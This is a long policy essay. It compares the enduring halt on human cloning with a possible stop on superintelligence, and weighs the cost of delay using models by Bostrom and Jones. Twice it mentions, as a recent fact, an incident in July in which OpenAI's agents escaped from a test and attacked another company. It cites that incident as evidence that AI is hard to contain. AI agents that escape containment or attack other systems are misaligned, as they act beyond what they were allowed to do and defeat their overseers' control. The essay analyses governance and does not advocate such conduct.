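To clone an adult animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg cell, which contains nearly all the egg's DNA, with the nucleus of one of the adult's body cells. If the egg begins to divide, it forms an embryo with the same nuclear genes as the adult. In reproductive cloning, scientists transfer the embryo to a womb to produce a baby. In research cloning (or therapeutic cloning), they keep the embryo in a laboratory for a few days and extract stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue.

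The Observer, a British newspaper, broke the news about Dolly on 23 February 1997, according to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Executive summary of cloning human beings*. The next day, President Bill Clinton asked the commission, a panel of advisers, for a review within ninety days in his *Letter to National Bioethics Advisory Commission Chair Harold Shapiro* (1997). Within days he also barred federal funding for attempts to clone people. MIT Technology Review's *Good-bye Dolly,…* objected that the funding ban stopped nothing, since as far as anyone knew, no one was doing such research.

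The panel's *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997) called any attempt to clone a child morally unacceptable "at this time". The panel's members agreed on this because the technique was unsafe, and they left the wider ethical questions open. They asked Congress for a ban that would expire after three to five years, with an official review of the science and the ethics before then. This was close to a conditional stop, but the ban would lapse unless Congress renewed it, even if nobody had shown cloning to be safe. In June, Clinton (1997) proposed similar legislation, with a review after five years.

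Critics attacked the time limit from both sides. The campaign group RAFI, now called ETC Group, said that a five-year ban was no ban at all, because it would let the outcry fade just as commercial cloning became practical. The libertarian magazine Reason later argued that scientists should adopt a moratorium instead, and that Congress should impose a temporary ban only if would-be cloners persisted.

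Congress never passed a ban on human cloning. The main bills would all have outlawed reproductive cloning, but their sponsors disagreed about research cloning. *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a survey by The New Atlantis, a journal that wants to ban both, lists the votes. The House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to ban both in 2001 and voted to ban both again in 2003, but the Senate never voted. In 2007 the House rejected a bill against reproductive cloning alone by 213 to 204. The closest thing to a federal rule is a 1998 letter from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to research review boards. It said that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed the FDA's permission, which the agency would not give while major safety questions remained.

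Some states passed their own bans. By 2015, seven had banned both kinds of cloning and ten had banned only the reproductive kind, while more than half of all states had no law on the subject. Sonfield (2002) lists five early state bans. Michigan's and Virginia's were permanent, while those of California, Louisiana and Rhode Island were due to expire in 2003. California and Rhode Island still had bans in 2015. Louisiana let its ban lapse, and no clone was reported afterwards.

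European governments moved faster, partly because they had started earlier. Nearly every country in Europe had made human cloning illegal before Dolly, as the philosopher Dan Brock noted in *Cloning Human Beings*, a paper written for the US commission. In one sentence, the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) bans any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. A government minister told the UK Parliament that 19 states signed on the opening day, 12 January 1998. Britain could not sign because it had not signed the parent convention. The protocol took effect in March 2001. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 24 states that have ratified it and nine, including France and Italy, that have only signed. Britain and Germany are not on the list. Members can leave with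 a little over three months' notice, but none has left.

The preamble describes human cloning as something that "may become a technical possibility", so these states banned a technology before anyone had it. The protocol is therefore a counterexample to Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which objects to a treaty against superintelligence on the grounds that nobody can ban what doesn't exist. However, the protocol's drafters could say exactly what a clone was, because they had seen a cloned sheep and everyone knows identical twins. The drafters of a superintelligence treaty would have no existing example to work from.

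The attempt at a worldwide treaty began in December 2001 and failed over research cloning, just as the bills in Congress had. The record of the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* shows that more than forty states, including Costa Rica and the US, supported a ban on all human cloning. A rival group, which included Belgium, China and the UK, wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question. In March 2005 the Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, against all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life.

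China, India and the UK opposed reproductive cloning but voted against the declaration because they thought its wording might also condemn research they allowed. In the United Nations press release on the vote, Singapore's delegate complains that others "hijacked" the initiative when everyone still agreed on banning reproductive cloning. The states that insisted on a wide ban thus lost a narrow one that almost everybody would have accepted. Advocates of a treaty on superintelligence run the same risk if they add more disputed limits on AI to it.

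Research cloning continued. The UK had explicitly permitted it in 2001, and in 2013 a team in Oregon, which has no law on cloning, obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. In February 2026 the South Korean company Clonell Therapeutics announced plans to make treatments from such cells in *Would You Clone Yourself for a Cure?* (2026). It says it grows its cloned embryos for seven days and never transfers them to a womb. Limits on related research can also loosen. Blaze Media's *The Netherlands may soon create human beings* (2026) reports that the Dutch Senate voted by 38 to 35 on 10 November 2026 to let scientists create embryos for research. The change now awaits royal assent. A narrow stop has thus survived beside active research for decades, which should reassure people who fear that a ban on one kind of AI would spread to everything near it. But scientists have become better at making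 cloned human embryos in that time, so a ban may not keep the necessary skills from developing, as some people hope it would.

### Safety, dignity and the dissenters

Wilmut's team in Scotland produced Dolly after 276 failures. Cloned animals often die before birth or have serious defects, and The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* gives two tentative explanations. The transplanted nucleus may keep behaving as it did in its original cell, such as a skin cell, instead of switching on the genes an embryo needs, and faulty placentas may cause many of the miscarriages. Testing whether cloning worked better in people would have put a child at risk. The US commission could recommend waiting because animal experiments would keep providing evidence in the meantime. Researchers could similarly keep studying existing AI models during a stop, though it is unclear how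 much they would learn about more capable models.

The safety argument supports a ban on cloning only until cloning becomes safe, while the dignity argument supports a permanent ban. The Council of Europe held that anyone who deliberately creates a genetically identical person treats people as instruments, and The New Atlantis' *Recommendations* argues that cloning would turn procreation into manufacturing. People who held either view could support the same ban while cloning remained dangerous. A limit on superintelligence could attract a similar coalition of people who think it unsafe for now and people who think nobody should ever build it. They would disagree about keeping the limit only once superintelligence began to look safe.

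Some philosophers thought the case against cloning was weak. Brock observed that the early reactions were much stronger than the reasons behind them, and argued that reproductive freedom creates a presumption in favour of access to cloning, which could, for example, give a biologically related child to a man with no sperm or a woman with no eggs. In *Clone me up, Scotty*, Savulescu (2015) mocks the idea of a right to genetic individuality, since about one birth in 300 involves identical twins. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks that sharing genes is itself a harm, but it doesn't answer the Council of Europe, which mentions natural twins in its preamble and objects to making genetically identical people on purpose.

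*Arguments for "Reproductive Cloning"* (2002), a staff paper of the President's Council on Bioethics, collected arguments against a ban, while a companion paper covered the other side. One argument was that people would break the ban or go to more permissive countries. Another was that public revulsion would fade once cloning was safe, as it had with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The first prediction seems to have been wrong so far, since nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. The second is untested. Healthy babies changed people's minds about IVF, but there are no known healthy cloned children to do the same for cloning, so the stop on cloning has helped to preserve the attitudes that support it. A stop on AI would begin without this advantage, because more than a billion people already use AI and many of them like it.

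### Why nobody has crossed the line

Legal bans cannot be the whole explanation, since clinics in more than two dozen US states could have tried to clone a human without breaking a state law on cloning. The FDA's letter was an obstacle, but the agency never followed up on it.

Weak demand probably did more than any statute to hold back human cloning. Brock reviewed the possible uses and concluded that no pressing human need required it. Most infertile couples could already use IVF or donated eggs and sperm. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor quoted in Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, sees no good reason to make a human clone. Cloning would also have disappointed its most eager customers, because parents who cloned a dead child would have had a different child with the same genes, and people who cloned themselves would have had a much younger twin.

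A few people claimed to have tried to clone a human. In 2002 Brigitte Boisselier, a chemist and a follower of a religion based on UFOs, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. She offered no evidence, and most observers regard the story as a hoax.

The line was also easy to state and hard to cross by accident, because a doctor who transfers a cloned embryo to a womb knows what the embryo is. Even so, legislators wrote the rule in different ways. According to The New Atlantis, US bills usually described a technique, the transfer of a nucleus into an egg, whereas Canada's law of 2004 covers any embryo whose chromosomes all come from one person, however it was made. The Canadian wording would still apply to a new technique. A limit on the computing power used to train AI resembles the US bills, because a developer with a more efficient method could build the same system without exceeding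 it.

Stigma discouraged the people best able to clone a human being. The US commission asked scientific societies to declare any attempt irresponsible, unethical and unprofessional, and a scientist who needs colleagues, grants and journals can hardly ignore such a judgement. Stigma also works across borders. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic enhancement, even though they have never explicitly coordinated and some of this technology might make them more competitive. Grace compares this to Victorian clothes, which many people admire but almost nobody wears in the street because it isn't customary.

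Research cloning later lost much of its purpose too. In 2006 the scientist Shinya Yamanaka found that four genetic factors could return adult mouse cells to an embryo-like state, and researchers did the same with human cells a year later. Greely says this let scientists use skin cells where they had once expected to need cloned embryos. Because the discovery replaced only research cloning, it helped the stop on reproductive cloning only indirectly, by giving laboratories less reason to practise on human embryos. The stop had also already held for the nine years between Dolly and the discovery.

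The halt to human cloning might come under strain if cloning ever offered rich people extra decades of life, because demand would no longer be weak and the halt would depend more on law and stigma. Futurism's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* describes a March 2026 investigation into R3 Bio, a company with billionaire backers. Its founder had reportedly pitched growing brainless clones into which ageing people could one day transplant their brains. The company denies that it intends to create human clones. José Cibelli, who tried to clone human embryos for stem cells in the early 2000s, thinks the plan faces many obstacles, including the law, safety and the lack of an artificial womb.

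### Cloning and AI compared

| | Human cloning | AI beyond a stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Few likely customers, and nothing to sell until a clinic can produce healthy children | Companies sell each new model and expect the next to earn more |
| Military value | No evident use | Governments regard AI as a source of military power |
| Ease of definition | One deliberate act, the transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb | Disputed, because developers can measure a model's score without knowing what it will be able to do |
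| Detectability | A fertility clinic could try in secret, though a DNA test could later identify a clone | The largest training runs need enormous numbers of chips, but better methods keep reducing the number |
| Substitutes | IVF, donated eggs and sperm, and reprogrammed adult cells | Specialised tools for some uses, but nothing as general |
| Reversibility | Each attempt affects one child and one family | Anyone with a model's weights can copy them, so nobody can reliably recall it |

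Profit is probably the most important difference. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), finds that actors have more readily given up a technology on their own when it took a long time to develop, its payoff was uncertain, and it offered nothing profitable to sell along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. Maas thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all. Even a nearly finished human cloning project would have had nothing to sell, whereas AI companies earn money at every step and can use it to pay for the next.

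AI also differs from cloning in its military value. A country that bans cloning is no worse off if its neighbour allows it, so each country can decide for itself without a treaty. But a country that stops developing AI while its rivals continue may fall behind them militarily. The cloning precedent shows that countries can all abstain from a technology when each prefers to abstain anyway, which is much easier than stopping AI would be.

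AI may be easier to control than human cloning in only one respect, detection, because for now inspectors could watch a few chipmakers more easily than every fertility clinic in the world. Whether mistakes can be reversed affects how important a stop on AI would be more than how easy it would be, because a mistake with AI could harm far more than one family.

### Broken limits

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes had been edited as embryos. This was germline editing, which makes changes that a person's descendants can inherit. Scientists had widely condemned it, but one determined researcher was enough to break the taboo. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and by April 2026 he was back at work, according to Gazeta.ru's *Япония введет уголовную ответственность за создание «дизайнерских детей»* (2026).

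The breach led other governments to strengthen their rules. Japanese guidelines already forbade transferring an edited embryo to a womb, but carried no penalties. Japan Today's *Japan eyes legal ban, penalties on implanting gene-edited human embryos* reports that an expert panel recommended a ban in December 2025, because nobody could yet assess the risks properly and unexpected changes might pass to later generations. The government was considering prison sentences of up to ten years. Parliament passed the law on 17 July 2026, and it takes effect a year later, nearly nine years after the twins' birth. UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному* explains that scientists may still do basic research under ministerial supervision, and doctors may edit cells in ways that affect only the patient, as they already do for sickle cell disease. Tsutomu Sawai of Hiroshima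 University expects that new safety evidence could justify revisiting the ban, and warns that people may meanwhile go to countries with weaker rules.

The limit on biological weapons failed on a much larger scale. The US gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing or possessing such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly expanded its programme, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Grace lists biological weapons among the technologies that people have held back, but wonders whether they are simply not very useful. The Soviet government evidently thought they were useful enough to justify breaking the treaty. This case is closer to AI than cloning is, because a state saw a military advantage and nobody could check what it was doing. Even so, most countries kept out of the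 field.

A breach matters more when one violator can do more harm. The ban on germline editing survived He Jiankui's experiment because the rest of the world could condemn it and carry on as before. If a single superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe, a limit on AI would have to hold everywhere, and a compliance record that would be very good for a cloning ban would be inadequate. Suppose that twenty organisations could each build a superintelligence, and that each has an independent 2% chance of breaking the rule in any year. The chance that at least one will break it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about one in three every year.

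### Limits that ended, or should have

In the mid-1970s, biologists who had learned to splice genes from one organism into another voluntarily suspended some experiments because they feared creating dangerous microbes. In 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, and replaced the moratorium with guidelines that still prohibited certain experiments. Reason cites this as the right model for cloning because the scientists lifted the moratorium once gene splicing appeared to pose no great danger.

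Asilomar is good evidence that a pause need not become permanent, as opponents of a stop on AI often predict it will. But the researchers set the rules for themselves, faced little commercial pressure then, and could do risky experiments in sealed laboratories with weakened organisms. AI companies now have investors and rivals to consider. The July break-in, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, suggests that containing AI is harder than containing bacteria.

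A limit can also last too long. According to Grace, the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people worldwide each year. At that rate, about 15 million people died over three decades. Nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved, since the early candidates might have failed or done harm, and the FDA's rule did not bind other countries. But a vaccine that prevented even 1% of those deaths would have saved about 150,000 people. The case shows that officials can hold back a valuable technology for decades, and that we can't assume a limit was wise because it lasted.

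### How common is restraint?

Grace uses the strep A ban to argue more broadly that valuable technologies are not inevitable. The essay lists other technologies that people seem to have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and new recreational drugs. Grace also doubts that economic pressure is as strong as people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

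Maas has collected many more examples. Those in the Verfassungsblog essay range from Edward Teller's plan for a nuclear bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima to a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began ended without a weapon. These programmes are more relevant to AI than cloning is, because nuclear weapons had obvious military value. However, several states did build them, and restraint by the majority offers little protection if one builder can endanger everyone.

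Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is. They remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, while abandoned designs get little mention or leave no record. People also tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology would never have worked, even when officials gave it up because of its risks.

Someone who searches history for restraint can just as easily make the opposite error and count technologies that failed for ordinary reasons. For example, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time were also poor. Some of the other cases were due to cost, political infighting or neglect, so they are weak precedents for a deliberate stop. Maas has said that the full list contains about 160 candidates and that many need much more investigation.

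Even 160 genuine cases would not show how often restraint succeeds, because the list leaves out failed attempts. The success rate would be 80% if people had tried and failed to hold back 40 other technologies, but about 9% if they had failed with 1,600. Failures are also hard to count, because almost every new technology has met objections and researchers would have to decide which objections amounted to a serious attempt. Many of the successes also involved only one or two countries, while a stop on AI would need to cover every country able to build it.

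It is also unclear how long restraint lasts. The economist Matt Clancy reviews reasons to think that inventors explore only part of what is possible, and that early accidents can determine which technologies win. If so, a technology that people pass over may stay unbuilt for a long time. Clancy also considers the opposite possibility, that there are few useful technologies and many routes to each. In that case, someone will probably reach them eventually. Superintelligence may fit the second case, since several companies are already approaching it with similar methods.

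### How far the precedent reaches

These cases are strong evidence that a stop on AI would have precedent, so its opponents need a better reason than novelty. Governments banned human cloning before anyone could do it, based on incomplete evidence and moral objections that many philosophers disputed, and few people now regard those governments as extremist.

The cases are weaker evidence that a stop on AI would hold, because almost nobody had much to gain from cloning. Grace answers that if superintelligence would probably kill its builders along with everyone else, it is worthless even to a selfish developer, and the apparent demand for it comes from a mistake. A stop would then require persuading developers more than policing them. This is a good argument if the danger can be shown clearly enough to convince all of them. As long as they disagree, the most optimistic developer may go ahead.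 Soviet officials also did not need to believe that biological weapons were safe in order to build them.

The precedent is therefore most relevant to a line that developers themselves would fear to cross, especially if they could earn most of the profits from AI without crossing it. It offers little evidence about a line just above today's models, where developers are already preparing the next product and consider it safe. It also can't show that either line would be worthwhile, because people gave up very little when they decided not to clone humans, while a stop on AI might delay cures and other benefits that millions of people want.

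## The cost of forgone benefits

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, as Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If more capable AI could have saved many of them, then stopping AI development would mean that people die who could have lived, even though nobody can identify them. Supporters of the halt to human cloning never had to answer this objection.

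Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like a risky operation for severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, to which opponents often compare it. The operation might kill the patient tomorrow, but without it the patient will probably die before long. Everyone now alive will also die if nothing changes, and superintelligence might change that. Bostrom's comparison is a good reply to anyone who treats the present as safe. But patients decide for themselves, whereas launching superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once, including healthy children and people who would refuse.

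### How soon the benefits would come

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. These experiences show that a short delay in medical progress can be fatal, but not how much AI would speed that progress up, and Amodei's five-to-ten-year timeline is a forecast.

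Some evidence supports the claim that stopping AI development would mean forgoing medical benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), an economic study of when to stop AI, cited AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, helps discover drugs and reads images, and AI has become far more capable since. However, the transformative abilities that OpenAI reported in its recent models were in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a computer can often check an answer at once. A new drug has to go through trials in people, and learning its effects over five years takes at least five years. Even Bostrom, who favours moving quickly, doubts that AI just short of human level would soon reduce deaths much, because most treatments need long trials and then more time to reach patients around the world.

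Slow trials do not by themselves reduce the harm a stop does to patients. If a cure takes eight years to reach patients after AI discovers it, a ten-year stop still delays the cure by ten years. The objection weakens only if trials, hospitals and money limit medical progress more than a shortage of ideas does. In that case, a more capable AI would add little to what existing AI can supply, and governments could save more lives by speeding up trials.

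The claim about growth is also uncertain. Jones supposes that AI could raise growth in consumption per person from 2% a year, the US average for the past 150 years, to 10%, and calls this giving AI the benefit of the doubt. Consumption would then double in about seven years instead of about 35. If growth did reach 10%, average consumption at the end of a ten-year stop would be less than half of what it would have been without the stop. Because this is an average, it doesn't show that poor people would receive the gains.

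### A break-even test

A simple test shows how much safety a delay must buy. Suppose that superintelligence will either kill everyone or cure everyone who is still alive when it arrives. If developers launch it now, the chance of disaster is p₀. If they wait T years, a share m of people die of ordinary causes each year, and the chance of disaster falls to p₁. People now alive have a better chance of reaching the cure with the delay when

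(1 − p₁)(1 − m)ᵀ > 1 − p₀.

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. After ten years at that rate, 92.7% of people alive today would still be living. If the risk today is 20%, a ten-year delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk to below about 13.7%.

To be worthwhile, a one-year delay would have to bring the risk below 19.4%, and a twenty-year delay below 7.0%. After about 30 years, no reduction would be enough, because more than a fifth of people now alive would have died while waiting. If the risk today were 5%, a ten-year delay could never be worthwhile, because more people would die during the delay than would be expected to die from an immediate launch.

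The answer also depends on a person's age. Someone with a 5% chance of dying each year, roughly that of an 80-year-old in a rich country, has only a 60% chance of surviving a ten-year delay, so even a perfectly safe launch at the end would not make up for the wait. For a young adult with a 0.1% chance of dying each year, the delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk from launching below 19.2%. Bostrom adds that people who are ill or poor have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch earlier. This is a serious objection to comfortable people recommending patience to everyone else, but it does not give the old and ill a right to gamble with the lives of the young, who have decades to lose.

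The test leaves out several things that favour delay. It ignores the ordinary years that people live while they wait. Someone who dies nine years into the delay has had nine years that a failed launch would have taken away. The test also assumes that a successful launch brings a cure. If no cure came, the people who died during the delay would have lost much less by missing the launch, and even a small reduction in risk could justify waiting. The test gives no weight to future people either. It also leaves out wealth, relief from suffering and protection against other dangers, which count against delay because a delay would postpone them.

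It also leaves out how much safer a delay would make AI, which is the most important unknown. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to study current models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were then too simple for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. The scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is even more favourable to delay. If developers put the extra time and most of their computing power into safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and development takes at most a year longer. A reduction of that size would easily pass the test, but customers would lose all the value of AI services in the first two years and 13% of it over five. The scenario's estimates are also a forecasting group's judgements, since nobody has measured how much a month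 of safety research reduces the danger.

### When people now alive should want to launch

Bostrom's timing model makes the same comparison in more detail. It assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, that a successful launch would give them 1,400, and that safety research reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year. It then calculates the launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life. The table shows some of the results.

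| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate speed. If safety research achieves almost nothing, the main effect of waiting is that more people die, and if it works very quickly, a short wait is enough. The best wait also depends on how people value their future years. If they value each future year 3% less than the one before, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, they should launch immediately.

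In the basic model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the remaining risk is above (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at one fortieth, or 2.5%, to match an average of 40 remaining years. But at that rate, about 560,000 people would die each day worldwide, more than three times the figure Bostrom gives. The constant rate produces the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the next few years, because most people now alive are fairly young.

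If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the model's best time to launch with Bostrom's death rate is when the risk reaches 18.6%, which takes eight months. With the corrected death rate of 0.75%, it is when the risk reaches 6%, which takes about 11 years, or somewhat less if the death rate rises as today's population ages. The model's case for haste therefore depends partly on a simplification, even for someone who accepts its ethics.

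Bostrom's preferred version is less sensitive to the death rate. It assumes that risk falls fastest between building human-level AI and deploying it widely, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. Bostrom therefore advises developers to build it quickly and then pause before deployment, or to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where developers need five years to build it and the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to pause for about nine months. Even if medicine had cut deaths almost to zero by then, the pause would lengthen only to 1.3 years. But if the risk started at 50%, the same fall in deaths would extend the pause from 1.3 years to 6.3.

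This would put the stopping point after developers had built human-level AI, much later than most advocates of a stop want. The advice is sound only if an AI does little harm before its developers deploy it. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents is a reason to doubt that, because it happened during a test. A more capable system might do its worst damage in the laboratory, during the months when learning is safest under the model's assumptions.

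### Whom to count

Two decades earlier, Bostrom (2003) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about delay. *Astronomical Waste* estimates how many people could live if humanity spread through the local supercluster of galaxies, which has about ten trillion stars. Even with only ten billion people around each star, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

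Bostrom uses this argument to support safety, even though it seems to strongly favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years would waste very little of what is possible, whereas extinction would waste all of it. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, raising the chance of doing so by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years, or 1% of that time. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, as long as it created no other danger.

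The two papers differ mainly in whom they count. The first takes what philosophers call the total view, which counts everyone who might ever live. The second takes a person-affecting view, which in Bostrom's version counts only people who already exist. *Astronomical Waste* notes that anyone with a person-affecting view must balance safety against the chance that people now alive will die of old age first. In the discussion that followed the second paper, recorded under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that the person-affecting view was not necessarily correct, all things considered.

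One critic in the discussion attached to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that this choice settles the answer before the modelling starts. If only existing people matter and only AI can save them from ageing, the critic argues, then they should accept enormous risks. The critic adds that existing people also care about the future. Governments plan decades ahead for climate change and longer for nuclear waste, and almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive went on to have a happy life. Another participant replies that people's behaviour suggests otherwise, since birth rates are falling and governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant ones. The participant also cites a survey in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad.

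Both sides may be partly right, because people can care about the future without caring about it as much as they care about their parents. Even modest concern for the future makes a delay easier to justify. Suppose that all future generations together count for as much as everyone now alive. To break even, a ten-year delay that starts from a 20% risk must then cut the risk to about 17%, rather than to 13.7%. People can favour a fairly long delay without accepting the arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste*, but only if they care about more than their own generation's lifespan.

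Discounting the future at 3% to 5% a year, as economists often do, could avoid this conclusion, but a rate that makes sense for money is a poor reason to ignore people who have not been born. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, shows that at 5%, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now.

### Other dangers

A stop would also postpone any help that AI could give against other threats. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could advise governments on avoiding war and help defeat new biological weapons. A pause would also leave the world exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, without better AI to counter them.

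Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) generalise this objection in *Existential Risk and Growth*, arguing that standing still is not safe if a dangerous technology already exists. Suppose that present technology carries a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 10% if people take 50 years to move beyond it, but about 5% if they take 25. Faster growth can shorten the dangerous period by producing technical solutions. It also makes people richer and so willing to pay more for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

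The argument works best for dangers that build up over time. Some danger may come from each new step, such as training a more capable model whose behaviour nobody can predict. Moving faster doesn't reduce that kind of risk, and it leaves less time to prepare. An earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth* acknowledges that acceleration can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration itself adds enough danger. Advocates of a stop believe the race between AI companies meets both conditions. According to a *Summary* of *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad also objects that the 2020 version assumes risk comes from consumption, when the worst risks probably come from new technology. If so, greater wealth gives less reason to expect the danger to pass.

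Stopping AI development at the frontier would also let most other technology advance, so an argument for growth in general is not necessarily an argument against such a stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument counts heavily against it only if the solutions to other dangers depend on AI beyond the stopping point.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the dangers that continue until someone launches it. In the model, waiting is worthwhile as long as safety research raises the chance of a good outcome by a larger percentage each year than other dangers reduce it. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of human extinction at one in six over the next century, or about 0.18% a year. If superintelligence would remove all of that risk, an assumption that favors opponents of a stop, a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk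 of launching from 20% to below about 18.5%. On the total view, this reduction is much larger than the one needed to make up for the lost years of starlight, but only about a quarter of the one needed to make up for ordinary deaths.

### Wealth and longer lives

Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Americans seem to value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gained, so society should use the AI. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost rises to 12% and society should stop at once.

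As people become richer, they value their lives more highly relative to extra consumption, so at some point the 1% annual risk is no longer worthwhile. That point depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should continue for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, which Jones finds more plausible, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a total risk of about 4%.

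The second model treats the risk as a single gamble and includes medical benefits from AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that society should accept. Jones uses γ to measure how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, and considers values of 2 or more the most realistic.

| How fast extra money loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
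|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the realistic rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small gamble, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. A lower death rate justifies a much larger gamble, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does. The objection to a stop therefore depends much more on medical progress than on economic growth, at least for people in rich countries. Jones notes that people in poor countries could reasonably accept larger risks for growth alone, because extra income matters far more to them.

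The figures need two qualifications. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many would consider extinction worse. The second model compares using AI with never using it, so its figures apply more to a permanent ceiling than to a delay. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait if the risk can be reduced first. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, a related model by the economists Growiec and Prettner sometimes produces an even more cautious result, in which people would prefer never to develop transformative AI.

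### Benefits below the line

Advocates of a stop reply that most benefits don't require superintelligence. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that Tool AI, which stays under human control, could provide almost everything people want. Medicine already has many brilliant researchers, and AI could make them far more productive without replacing them. Narrow systems are already superhuman at some scientific tasks, and developers could link several limited systems into a more powerful one that people can understand. Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

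If this is right, the objection is weaker, because a stop would forgo less and fewer people would die while it lasted. If tools below the line halved the death rate, a ten-year delay starting from a 20% risk would have to bring the risk below about 16.9% to be worthwhile, instead of 13.7%. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that medicine would soon cut age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence. His paper does not estimate how likely that is, although it could reverse the paper's advice to move quickly. Jones's results also weaken the objection, because if the medical gains are available below the line, crossing it would mostly add wealth, which justifies only a small risk.

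However, the evidence that tools would be enough is still incomplete. A system that predicts protein shapes solves one step of a long process, and nobody yet knows whether researchers with such tools would need decades or centuries to defeat ageing. Aguirre replies that humanity can build superintelligence later and "almost everyone" will still enjoy the benefits. That is fair for a short wait, but after 30 years at today's death rate, about a fifth of the people now alive would be dead. The real share would be higher because the survivors would be older.

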